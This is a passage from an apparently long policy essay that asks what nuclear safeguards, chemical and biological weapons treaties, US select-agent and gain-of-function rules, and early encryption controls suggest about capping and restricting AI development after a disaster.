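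The second shock came in 1991, when inspectors found a secret weapons programme in Iraq after the Gulf War. The IAEA had been checking the sites Iraq declared. The safeguards' designers had apparently assumed that making bomb material was too big an operation to hide, so inspectors had few means of looking elsewhere. In 1997 the IAEA's board endorsed the Additional Protocol, which makes a state declare more of its activities and lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice.

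Neither event killed anyone, so both were closer to warning shots than to disasters. Each exposed a specific gap in the rules, as Chernobyl did. The repairs were slow and incomplete. The Additional Protocol took six years and remains voluntary. By 2014 it was in force in 118 of the 184 states it was meant for. The Suppliers Group did not meet between 1978 and the discovery in Iraq, and during that time Iraq bought centrifuge parts from Western companies. The United States later persuaded the group to waive its full-safeguards rule for India, whose test had led to the group's creation.

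The AI equivalent of discovering Iraq's secret nuclear program would be discovering a large secret training run in a country that had agreed to a limit. The Iraqi case suggests that governments would then widen inspections, though perhaps not for several years.

### The Baruch Plan and the bargain that replaced it

The largest nuclear shock was the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The first American proposal for controlling the technology, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, appeared in March 1946. It rejected a ban backed only by inspection and "similar police-like methods", because states would obstruct and deceive the inspectors. It proposed instead that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Acton points out that the report considered only whether inspectors could prevent a state from building a bomb, not whether they might deter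 it.

Bernard Baruch took a version of this plan to the United Nations in June 1946. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which had no bombs, rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to one of the studies that Hatz (2025) reviews in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Another study attributes the plan's failure to Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics. Hatz draws on this literature to warn that rivals are unlikely to accept an AI plan that locks in one country's lead. A global cap on training would lock in that lead if the leading country could keep the models it had already trained.

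The United States then barred transfers of nuclear technology by law from 1946 to 1954, but Soviet spies had already taken many of the secrets, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. President Eisenhower reversed the policy in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, which offered nuclear technology for civilian use and proposed the agency that became the IAEA in 1957.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned this offer into a bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities. In return, the treaty provided for "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful use. All parties also agreed to work in good faith towards disarmament. An American official wrote at the time that the disarmament promise was "essentially hortatory" and presented no problems. It has since caused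 problems, because many non-aligned states oppose stricter inspections until the nuclear powers disarm.

Sharing nuclear technology made the restriction easier to accept, since a country that gave up nuclear weapons could still have reactors. But the same equipment and training could also help a weapons programme. In the inequality, sharing lowered B but could raise H₁, the harm that remains under the restriction.

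An AI version might avoid some of this difficulty. Hatz describes a proposal called "Chips for Peace", in which member countries would regulate their most advanced models, share the benefits widely and deny chips to countries that stayed out. A member could use a model over the internet without receiving its weights or the chips it runs on. If the member cheated, the supplier could cut off access, which is much easier than taking back a reactor. But a country that depended on a foreign supplier might object for the same reasons the Soviet Union did.

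### What other agreements add

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) compares the IAEA with four other security arrangements to see which features of such agreements matter. The four are the American-Russian START treaties on nuclear arsenals, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports. For each arrangement, the paper examines its purpose, its powers, how members make decisions and a case in which someone broke or undermined the rules.

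They conclude that verification is essential. The biological convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme under it until defectors exposed the programme. The comparison is suggestive, but the five agreements differ in too many ways for us to isolate the effect of inspection. Iraq and Iran also hid programmes from an agency that had inspectors.

The cases are better evidence about how agreements break down. Under the original START treaty, each side could keep inspectors permanently at some of the other's missile plants, among the most intrusive arrangements the two countries had accepted. Russia stopped inspections under the successor treaty, New START, in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February. President Vladimir Putin gave Western support for Ukraine as the main reason, which was unrelated to how well the inspections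 worked. An AI agreement between the United States and China could collapse in the same way over Taiwan. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, Russia has instead stayed in and blocked updates to the list of controlled goods, because members decide everything by consensus and have no formal way to expel anyone. Wasil and colleagues argue that an AI body would need technical staff who could keep up with the field. Wassenaar's history suggests that the body would also need the authority to change its own thresholds without every member's consent.

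### Chips in place of uranium

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes what a comparable system for AI would require. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which called for the immediate halt discussed earlier, but here he considers only how governments could keep the option of restraint open.

In this scheme, chips take the place of uranium. A handful of factories make virtually all the most advanced AI chips, and they depend on equally scarce equipment, such as the lithography machines that print the circuits. Large data centres correspond to enrichment plants because they turn the scarce input into something dangerous. Owners would have to move every cluster of chips above a certain size into a monitored data centre, and all new chips would have to go to monitored data centres too. A limit on training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations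 used to train a model) would take the place of the significant quantity, and no one could train a model above it. States would check one another's compliance, as they do with nuclear material.

Under this plan, existing models would stay in use as long as none was catastrophically dangerous. Future users would therefore be the ones to lose out, because they would not get the models that developers could otherwise have trained.

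Counting chips is simpler than weighing plutonium, since a chip is a separate object that can carry a serial number. Finding hidden chips is harder than finding hidden nuclear material, because chips emit no radiation. Some are already in military data centres that no government wants foreigners to visit, and smugglers have moved others out of sight. Inspectors would also have to know how the chips had been used, which a count can't show. If a kilogram of uranium-235 goes missing, the accounts show a shortfall, but a chip that has spent a month on forbidden training is still in its rack and looks no different.

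This is difficult because the same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work. Turning low-enriched uranium into bomb parts takes months, but an operator can switch a cluster from answering customers' questions to training a new model by loading different software. Monitoring would therefore have to be almost continuous. Barnett hopes that devices in the hardware could distinguish training from ordinary use without revealing trade secrets. If rivals did not trust those devices, the last resort would be to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it, but this would also end the ordinary use the scheme was meant to protect.

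The limit also has to take effect before a dangerous model exists. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, according to Barnett, but a small cluster can run it afterwards. Nor can anyone prove that every copy of its weights has been deleted. Nuclear controls likewise focus on the production of nuclear material, which is far easier to spot than a finished bomb.

### How long would a fixed compute cap last?

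Suppose governments cap each training run at C operations. If better algorithms and data make training g times as efficient each year, then after t years a run at the cap can achieve what would have taken C × gᵗ operations at the start. This number is the cap's effective compute. If efficiency triples each year, effective compute after three years is 27 times the original cap.

The number of chips that inspectors must watch shrinks accordingly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the threefold rate to show that a model needing 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024 and about 370 in 2025.

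Even so, the cap would slow the growth of effective compute. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If that continued for three years without a cap, effective compute would end up 125 times as high as it would with one.

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study, and newer estimates disagree widely. The latest, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026), combines four estimates into a rate of 0.92 log points a year, a factor of about 2.5 (e^0.92). At that rate, a fixed cap would allow about 16 times the effective compute after three years. But this figure mainly reflects the falling cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance, while the effect of a training cap depends on how much compute training needs. For training, Epoch AI's *The least understood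 driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a rate of about nine times a year among the developers with the best algorithms.

The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how fast the training compute needed for a given capability level falls after the first model reaches it. This kind of estimate may be the most relevant after a disaster, because a model with the dangerous capability would already exist and the cap would be meant to stop others from reproducing it.

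The table applies each central rate to a fixed cap. The last column gives the time until someone could train a model as capable as the dangerous model without exceeding the cap, if governments set the cap at 1% of the compute that model used.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute after 3 years | Time until a 1% cap fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 16× | 5.0 years |
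| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 3× | 27× | 4.2 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 9× | 729× | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 1,000× | 2.0 years |
| MIRI | 60× | 216,000× | 1.1 years |

These figures assume that efficiency would improve as fast under a cap as it has without one, but it might improve more slowly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the measured gains came from two changes, chiefly the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Those changes help much more in large training runs than in small ones. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain over a decade, but for very small models the gain could be only about 20-fold. If developers could no longer make their runs larger, they might lose much of this progress. Epoch AI takes the argument seriously but doubts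 that it is conclusive, because models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data.

Progress could also speed up under a cap if AI systems took over the research. Tadepalli modelled this with the stock of chips and the number of human researchers held constant. In his central case, each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of two needed to keep progress accelerating. Progress became self-sustaining in 49% of the simulations when he varied the inputs across the published evidence, but he warns that the data are too noisy to treat this figure as a probability. The possibility of such acceleration is why Barnett wants to restrict research as well as chips.

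Nuclear policy offers a precedent for restraining research and development. The United States has discouraged reprocessing at home and abroad for most of the period since 1976, though it still does basic research on it. But governments have also allowed efficiency gains without asking how they would affect the chokepoint. In 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a plant that would enrich uranium with lasers. The company behind it had promoted the design as smaller and less energy-intensive than a centrifuge plant, but those features could also make a secret copy harder to find. The regulator considered the risk of proliferation to be someone else's responsibility. According to Acton, the company's own assessment of that risk was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies.

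The IAEA's plutonium threshold has been 8 kg since at least 1980, when its first safeguards glossary appeared, and the dispute about it concerns a factor of two. A compute threshold might have to be halved every few months. Each reduction would extend the restrictions to smaller developers, such as universities and hospitals, and to more of their harmless projects, so more benefits would be lost. Barnett thinks this kind of control would probably become infeasible if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer chip.

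### The dispute over the analogy

Some critics reject the comparison altogether. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a weapon, and that governments cannot withhold any of its inputs as they can enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have taken large numbers of advanced chips into China, and Chinese firms may eventually make their own. The article also points out that even one old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually.

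Klyman and Piliero accept that chips are a chokepoint for training, but they object that AI has no line between civil and military use, since a model that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They add that private firms lead the field. In 2023 companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models and governments produced two. They think very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has published it. They would rather have governments agree on how to use AI, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for their warships at sea.

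Private ownership is probably the least serious of these objections, because governments already license and inspect privately owned nuclear plants. The lack of a clear line between civilian and military uses matters more, but the nuclear line was never as clear as it looks now. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* that most proliferation crises were arguments about where the line lay, and that states settled it through long negotiation. Even today, most states believe that the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets them enrich uranium if they declare it, while the United States reads the treaty more narrowly.

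The most serious objection is that AI is a general technology, so restricting it would mean giving up more benefits. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the treaty leaves most of that industry free to operate. AI is already used in much more of the economy, and no one has found an AI equivalent of enrichment, a step that dangerous uses need and most useful ones don't. But if AI's value does rise gradually with capability, a country that accepts a cap slightly below the frontier gives up only part of that value.

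Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many make comparisons that do not depend on the technologies being alike. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence, to describe competition between states more precisely. Others use nuclear history, such as the Baruch Plan, as a warning. Such comparisons can be useful because the technologies differ, as when they show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Radical proposals from the 1940s also make it easier to discuss equally ambitious ones now, because serious statesmen once considered handing the whole technology to an international body.

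This is a good argument for studying nuclear history, but a weaker one for copying nuclear institutions. Hatz included only works that drew on a nuclear case to make recommendations about AI, so it is unsurprising that the writers found the comparison useful. Many of them also criticise the idea of an "IAEA for AI". They doubt that inspectors could track software as they track uranium, or that an international body could keep up with the technology.

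Several also argue that Hiroshima led governments to agree about the bomb's dangers, and that they have no such agreement about AI. If so, a disaster might produce one. Röhrlich considers that version of history too simple. Several leading figures of the early nuclear age believed that the bomb would spread whatever they did, and governments took more than a decade after the war to create the first international nuclear authority. States eventually adopted what they could agree on, which was not always what would have worked best.

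Governments would have to establish a compute cap faster than they established the IAEA, which was founded twelve years after Hiroshima. If the computing needed for a given model fell by two-thirds each year, it would fall by a factor of more than 500,000 in that time. Baker's (2023) analysis of nuclear arms control, one of the more hopeful works in Hatz's review, argues that verifying an AI agreement could become about as manageable as the problems nuclear inspectors have already handled. That would require inspectors to concentrate on hardware, and governments to develop the methods and institutions before they need them.

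## What does the control of dangerous biology and chemistry suggest for AI?

A compute cap works only while training a dangerous model takes more chips than anyone can hide. Once it takes fewer, governments would have to control a capability whose ingredients are common, as they always have in biology and chemistry. Dangerous bacteria live in soil and in hospital laboratories, and factories use toxic chemicals by the tonne. Governments have still controlled chemical weapons fairly well, by banning toxic chemicals when they are meant for weapons and by sending inspectors into factories. They have done worse with biology. American rules on dangerous pathogens seem to have made legitimate research slower and more expensive, and nobody has managed to measure how much harm they prevented.

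Harris, in *Concluding Observations*, arranges technologies on a line by how easily governments can control them, from nuclear technology (easiest) through biology to information technology (hardest). AI belongs in two places on this line, with the training of leading models nearer the nuclear end and finished models at the information technology end.

### Bans on a purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to make or keep biological agents of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but a state that fills bombs with the same bacteria breaks the treaty. Because the ban depends on purpose rather than a list of germs, it covers pathogens that nobody had discovered or engineered in 1975, without restricting medical work.

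The Biological Weapons Convention provides no inspectors, so it is difficult to find out what a state intends. A member that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, but any permanent member can veto an investigation. Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol for declarations and visits before the United States rejected it in 2001. Harris notes that the American biotechnology and pharmaceutical industries had opposed on-site inspections.

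Biological inspectors would also have had a harder job than nuclear inspectors. Missing plutonium shows up as a discrepancy in the accounts, but bacteria multiply, so the number of vials is a poor guide to how much a laboratory could produce. Defensive programmes also study the same agents as offensive ones.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also defines what it bans by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, in an amount that fits that purpose. But this treaty adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which help inspectors decide where to look. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with almost no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin, and a state may hold no more than a tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses. Schedule 3 covers chemicals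 that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War and manufacturers now use to make plastics.

Members must declare plants that handle more than set amounts of these chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons then sends inspectors, with stricter rules for the more dangerous chemicals. A member can also demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, although none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

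The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules list chemicals to guide inspectors, but the treaty's ban also covers unlisted chemicals used as weapons. Chlorine is not listed, because waterworks everywhere need it, but Syria still violated the treaty when its forces dropped chlorine on Syrian towns. In 2018, attackers whom Britain identified as Russian military intelligence officers poisoned a former spy in Salisbury with an unlisted nerve agent. The treaty already prohibited this, and its members added that family of agents to Schedule 1 the following year.

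By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. But inspections did not stop Syria from cheating. It joined in 2013, declared an arsenal for destruction, and used sarin again in 2017.

The chemical weapons treaty may have inspectors, while the biological weapons treaty has none, because the chemical industry helped design the inspections and the biotechnology industry resisted them. A militarily useful stock of chemical weapons also weighs many tonnes, so making it requires a plant that inspectors can find. Disaster played a part too. Iraqi forces killed thousands of Kurds with gas at Halabja in 1988, when treaty negotiations had already dragged on for years. Two treaties are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

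### The Australia Group

In 1984 United Nations investigators confirmed that chemical weapons had been used in the war between Iran and Iraq. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients and much of the equipment from Western companies, often legally. Several governments tightened their export rules, but each had its own list of controlled goods, so a buyer refused in one country could try another. Australia called a meeting in 1985 to align the lists. The resulting Australia Group now includes 42 countries and the European Union. The group is not based on a treaty. Its members agree on which exports need a licence, tell one another when they refuse one, and consult before approving a sale that another member has refused.

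The group could start quickly because it only asked governments to coordinate powers they already had. In the early 1990s, its members added pathogens and the equipment for growing them to the items they controlled. By 2016, according to Harris, they controlled more than 125 pathogens and toxins and nine categories of equipment. Some developing countries object that a club of suppliers is withholding technology that both conventions entitle them to use peacefully.

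An export list works best when buyers have to import what it covers. Harris observes that much of the material and equipment for engineering pathogens is now available worldwide, so a refusal by the group's members to export it matters less than it once did. An AI export list would likewise become less effective whenever a country outside the group published a model comparable to those on the list.

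### The anthrax letters

In 1995 an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a supplier of laboratory cultures. He used a forged letterhead to pass off his home as a laboratory, and the supplier shipped the vials (Morse 2015, *Pathogen Security*). Its staff became suspicious only when he phoned to complain about the delay and described the experiments he was planning. No law prevented him from owning the bacteria, so prosecutors could charge him only with fraud.

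Morse, who worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), helped chair the committee the government set up in response. Congress adopted the committee's framework in 1996 and ordered officials to list "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that pose a severe threat to public health. The first list drew on the Australia Group's list. From April 1997, any laboratory that shipped or received a select agent had to register.

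In the autumn of 2001 someone sent anthrax spores through the American mail, infecting 22 people and killing five of them. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held the bacteria. The CDC's answer was probably incomplete, because laboratories had to register only if they had sent or received the bacteria since 1997. Like Chernobyl and Iraq, the attacks exposed a specific gap in the rules, and this time legislators closed it within a year.

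The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 barred certain people from possessing select agents, including anyone convicted of a serious crime and citizens of countries the government considered sponsors of terrorism. A second law in June 2002 required every laboratory holding select agents to register, secure them and submit its staff for government background checks. By the end of 2012, more than 400 facilities and 13,171 people had approval.

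These measures mainly kept outsiders away. The Justice Department later concluded that the spores in the letters had come from a federal laboratory, whose staff already had access to them. Officials therefore added safeguards against insiders, such as continuing assessments of employees, for the 13 agents they considered most dangerous. Singling out these agents also addressed scientists' complaint that the original rules treated every listed agent alike, which made work on the less dangerous ones needlessly hard.

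There is little evidence on whether the rules prevent attacks. Laboratories filed 727 reports of losses and releases between 2004 and 2010, and none involved a theft. Investigators confirmed that one package was lost in 3,412 transfers, and the FBI found that a shipping company had destroyed it. But nobody has comparable figures from before the rules, so the number of thefts the rules prevented is unknown. Many of the agents also occur in nature, where laboratory security does not apply.

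Germany had anthrax hoaxes in 2001 but passed no new biosecurity law. It already licensed scientists who worked with dangerous pathogens, under public-health rules that go back to 1900. Americans treated the problem as keeping weapons from terrorists, while Germans treated it as part of controlling infectious disease. After an AI disaster, governments would face the same choice between a list of dangerous models and general safety rules for every developer.

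### What the select-agent rules cost

In 2010, Dias and colleagues published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that remains the main attempt to measure how much the rules hindered research. They compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, counting papers, authors, collaborations between institutions and American research money spent. They left out review articles and other papers that the rules would not affect. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that the rules did not cover.

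The table shows Morse's figures for papers per million dollars of funding. The last column gives the number each field would have produced if its output per dollar had fallen only as much as that of *Klebsiella* research.

| Organism | Before 2002 | After 2002 | After 2002, at the *Klebsiella* rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 11 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 9 |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 17 |

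By this estimate, each million dollars of funding produced about eight fewer anthrax papers and three fewer Ebola papers than it otherwise would have. The rules probably did not cause the whole shortfall. Morse notes that the study did not account for changes in the kind of research, the rising price of laboratory animals, or the cost of animal work in high-containment laboratories, which research on *Klebsiella* does not need. Universities were also asking scientists to pay more of their own salaries from grants. Funding rose sharply after the attacks, and when that happens, much of the new money may go to buildings and new researchers before the number of papers rises.

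Scientists published more papers on Ebola and anthrax after 2002, and more institutions took part, although many of the newcomers soon left. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew in Ebola research but fell in anthrax research that did not involve live, dangerous bacteria, so caution may have spread to work that the rules hardly restricted.

Interviews help explain the loss of efficiency. In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Elizabeth Casman, who led the analysis, said that some projects took twice as long because of the paperwork, and that laboratories were spending research money on guards, cameras and walls. Scientists had to record exact volumes even when they moved a sample between containers in the same room. Lisa Hensley, an army virologist, said that clearance to work in a high-containment laboratory had taken about a month in 1998 and now took six to nine months. She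 had also waited nine months for a German laboratory to send a virus sample from an American soldier who had died of the infection.

Much of this burden came from how officials wrote the rules, and they could reduce it without dropping the rules. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators said the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the background check the most effective part of the rules.

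### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2026

The select-agent rules restrict who may hold a pathogen, and a separate set of American policies restricts what scientists may do with one. Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. According to the U.S. Government (2014), this research can help scientists judge which infections could cause a pandemic and develop treatments. The danger is that an altered virus could escape.

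In early 2012, influenza researchers agreed to a voluntary moratorium on some bird flu experiments. Two years later, a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories led the government to stop new funding for certain work on influenza, SARS and MERS. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, explains this decision in *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014). The pause affected 21 projects already under way, and officials later exempted ten of them, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. In December 2017, the government replaced the pause with a new procedure for reviewing proposals for such research.

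In May 2024 the White House announced wider reviews of risky pathogen research, prompted by COVID-19 and by concern about American-funded studies of bat viruses in Wuhan, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Universities had a year to prepare. On 5 May 2025, the day before the rules were due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federally funded work that might count as dangerous.

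The deadline passed without a policy. Reason (2025) reported that critics of gain-of-function research were disappointed and that there were signs NIH was still funding risky virology. The replacement policy came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) no longer relies on a list of pathogens. It covers any biological agent and names seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or recreating an extinct one. Federal agencies may not fund an experiment that seeks one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of achieving it, if the experiment could have "significant negative societal consequences". If an experiment only might lead to such an outcome, a new independent board must first confirm that it is permitted. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for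 up to five years. Privately funded research is largely outside the policy unless Congress passes a law.

Dropping the list meant that scientists could no longer avoid review by choosing an unlisted virus, but it also made it harder to tell which research the policy covered. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, said that officials could apply the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should pay for safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps to detect and treat disease.

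The 2025 suspension gives some idea of what a broad boundary catches. It stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and can be treated. Some of the others were antibody studies with no direct link to a pathogen. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reported in September that all 40 would stay suspended. Under the policy, the suspension lasts until agencies have issued their guidance, which was due in mid-November 2026, and the review system is in place. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees.

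### When nobody agrees on the cause

Nobody has settled where the virus behind COVID-19 came from. Some people suspect a laboratory in Wuhan, and others think it came from wild or farmed animals. American intelligence agencies have reached opposite conclusions, mostly with low confidence. President Trump nevertheless used the laboratory theory to justify the 2025 order, according to Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory*.

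If a laboratory started the pandemic, governments should restrict risky experiments, but if animals did, scientists should look harder for dangerous viruses in wildlife so that they can recognise the next one early. In October 2026 NIH revived a network for studying emerging diseases but banned it from hunting for new viruses in wild animals. Researchers consider the ban at odds with the network's mission, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). The ban could prevent an accident with a newly collected virus, but if the next pandemic comes from animals, it will have removed a source of warning. In the terms used earlier, H₁ could then exceed H₀, and the restriction would do net harm even before counting the forgone benefits.

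A government can restrict a dangerous capability without relying on a disputed account of what caused a disaster. The 2014 funding pause followed accidents that nobody disputed, and it covered only three kinds of virus. Lipsitch argues for oversight because such research could cause a pandemic, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports, and that risk exists whether or not the research has already caused one. After an epidemic or blackout that people only suspected AI of causing, legislators could likewise rely on tests of what current models can do. Those tests would still be valid if investigators later found that AI was not the cause.

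### Mirror life

Scientists sometimes call for a limit before anything has gone wrong, as they did with the recombinant DNA pause of the 1970s. A recent case is mirror life. Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but life uses only one. A mirror organism, which nobody has yet made, would be a microbe built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working towards mirror cells, warned in the journal *Science* that such a microbe might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They urged that nobody create one without strong evidence that it would be safe.

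The United States acted on the warning within two years. Its 2026 policy lists the creation of mirror organisms among the outcomes that federal money may not support. This limits funding, but no government had passed a law against the research by September 2026, according to 虎嗅网, and scientists disagreed about whether a ban was wise at that stage.

Forgoing mirror microbes required little sacrifice. No company sold them, few laboratories were trying to make them, and the technology was probably at least a decade away. Chemists can also make mirror-image molecules for use as drugs without a living mirror cell, so most of the medical benefit remains. AI developers would give up far more by stopping at today's level of capability. A closer parallel would be forgoing a specialised model for making pathogens more dangerous, because few legitimate customers would miss it.

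### Biological limits on AI models

The 2026 policy places almost no restrictions on AI. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even when scientists use software to design new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. The restrictions apply once someone proposes to make the agent. *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (Nextgov, 2026) reports that a White House group will monitor the use of AI in biology instead. Drawing the line at making the agent is reasonable because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone and a laboratory is easier to inspect than a calculation. But the policy constrains only laboratories that have some reason to obey it, and a terrorist with a capable model has no such reason.

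**Screening DNA orders** can catch a dangerous design before anyone uses it to build an organism. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. These companies can compare each sequence with those of known dangerous agents and ask who the customer is. Screening works the same whether the design came from a textbook or an AI model, and it hardly affects most customers. Harris records that two industry associations committed to screening and that the American government issued guidelines for it. But when screening is voluntary, a buyer can look for a company that does not take part. The law also lags behind the technology. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that the select-agent rules cover only whole genomes, not shorter sequences of concern. Screening software must also keep up with AI tools that design sequences unlike any in its database.

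**Limits on users** would apply the select-agent approach to models through staged access, with only registered laboratories getting the full biological capability. In the 1995 plague case, the supplier's paperwork check missed a forged letterhead, but an employee caught the problem by listening to what the customer wanted to do. This suggests that a developer would also need to watch how people use a model after checking their identity.

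**Limits on purposes** are harder to enforce, because a developer sees a request but not the intention behind it. An AI law could follow the Chemical Weapons Convention by forbidding any use of a model to develop a weapon, in terms general enough not to go out of date, and keeping a separate list of warning signs to guide developers and inspectors. The list could then change every few months without renegotiating the ban.

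**Removing hazardous training data** is meant to prevent a model from learning dangerous information. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models of about seven billion parameters with and without documents related to biological threats. The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and about as well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. But they could still use such information if it was in the prompt. The models were also small, and a far more capable one might work out much of what its developers had left out.

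Identity checks and monitoring no longer apply once a developer publishes a model's weights. Data removal has a clear advantage here, because every copy of the model has the same gap in its knowledge.

Experts tend to favour using several such measures together. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 specialists about 27 measures, including identity checks, gradual release, careful selection of training data and "unlearning", which tries to remove a capability after training. At least 91% thought each measure technically feasible. Between 51% and 84%, depending on the risk, agreed that filtering a model's inputs and outputs would be effective. These figures reflect opinions, not test results. The respondents, fewer than 8% of whom worked in industry, were told to assume that competent regulators would oversee the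 measures.

### Do cures and weapons need the same knowledge?

One objection to all these limits is that medicine and weapons draw on the same knowledge. A vaccine designer has to understand how a virus escapes the immune system, and the American government's list of prohibited outcomes includes enhancing a virus's ability to do so. In 2022, researchers at a small American drug company reported that software they used to avoid toxic molecules would propose toxic ones if they reversed its goal. The suspended tuberculosis projects are evidence that restricting dangerous biology can also stop useful work.

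The knowledge needed for medicine overlaps only partly with the knowledge needed for weapons. Harris wrote in 2016 that producing a weapons-grade biological agent and spreading it effectively was much harder than people generally believed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its 1993 anthrax attack in Tokyo failed. It turned to sarin and attacked the city's subway in 1995. Few doctors or drug designers need to know how to turn an agent into a weapon, so removing that material from a model would hinder medicine very little and might prevent a good deal of harm.

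This answer is weaker for contagious agents, which spread without a delivery system and could do the most damage. It is also weaker for general skills, such as working out why an experiment failed. That skill is valuable to a cancer laboratory because it applies to almost any experiment, but it could help a terrorist for the same reason. Developers cannot remove it by deleting a few documents from the training data, and a model without it would be a poor research assistant.

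For general skill, vetting users is therefore more promising than removing knowledge, because approved scientists keep the whole benefit. But vetting excludes people the system does not recognise, such as students, small companies and laboratories in countries that the supplier distrusts. Many scientists who study diseases of poor countries work in those laboratories and would be among the first to lose access.

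## Can software be restricted once it is in use?

Vetting works only while the supplier can still refuse someone. A company can cut off a user if it runs the model on its own computers, but not if it has handed out copies. The older software that governments tried to restrict was distributed as copies, and the restrictions mostly failed or caused harm themselves. In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to two models that Anthropic ran for its customers, and within hours nobody could use either model.

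### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Its main users were once soldiers, diplomats and spies. Until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, so a company needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. Officials wanted foreign governments and criminals to keep using codes that American intelligence agencies could break.

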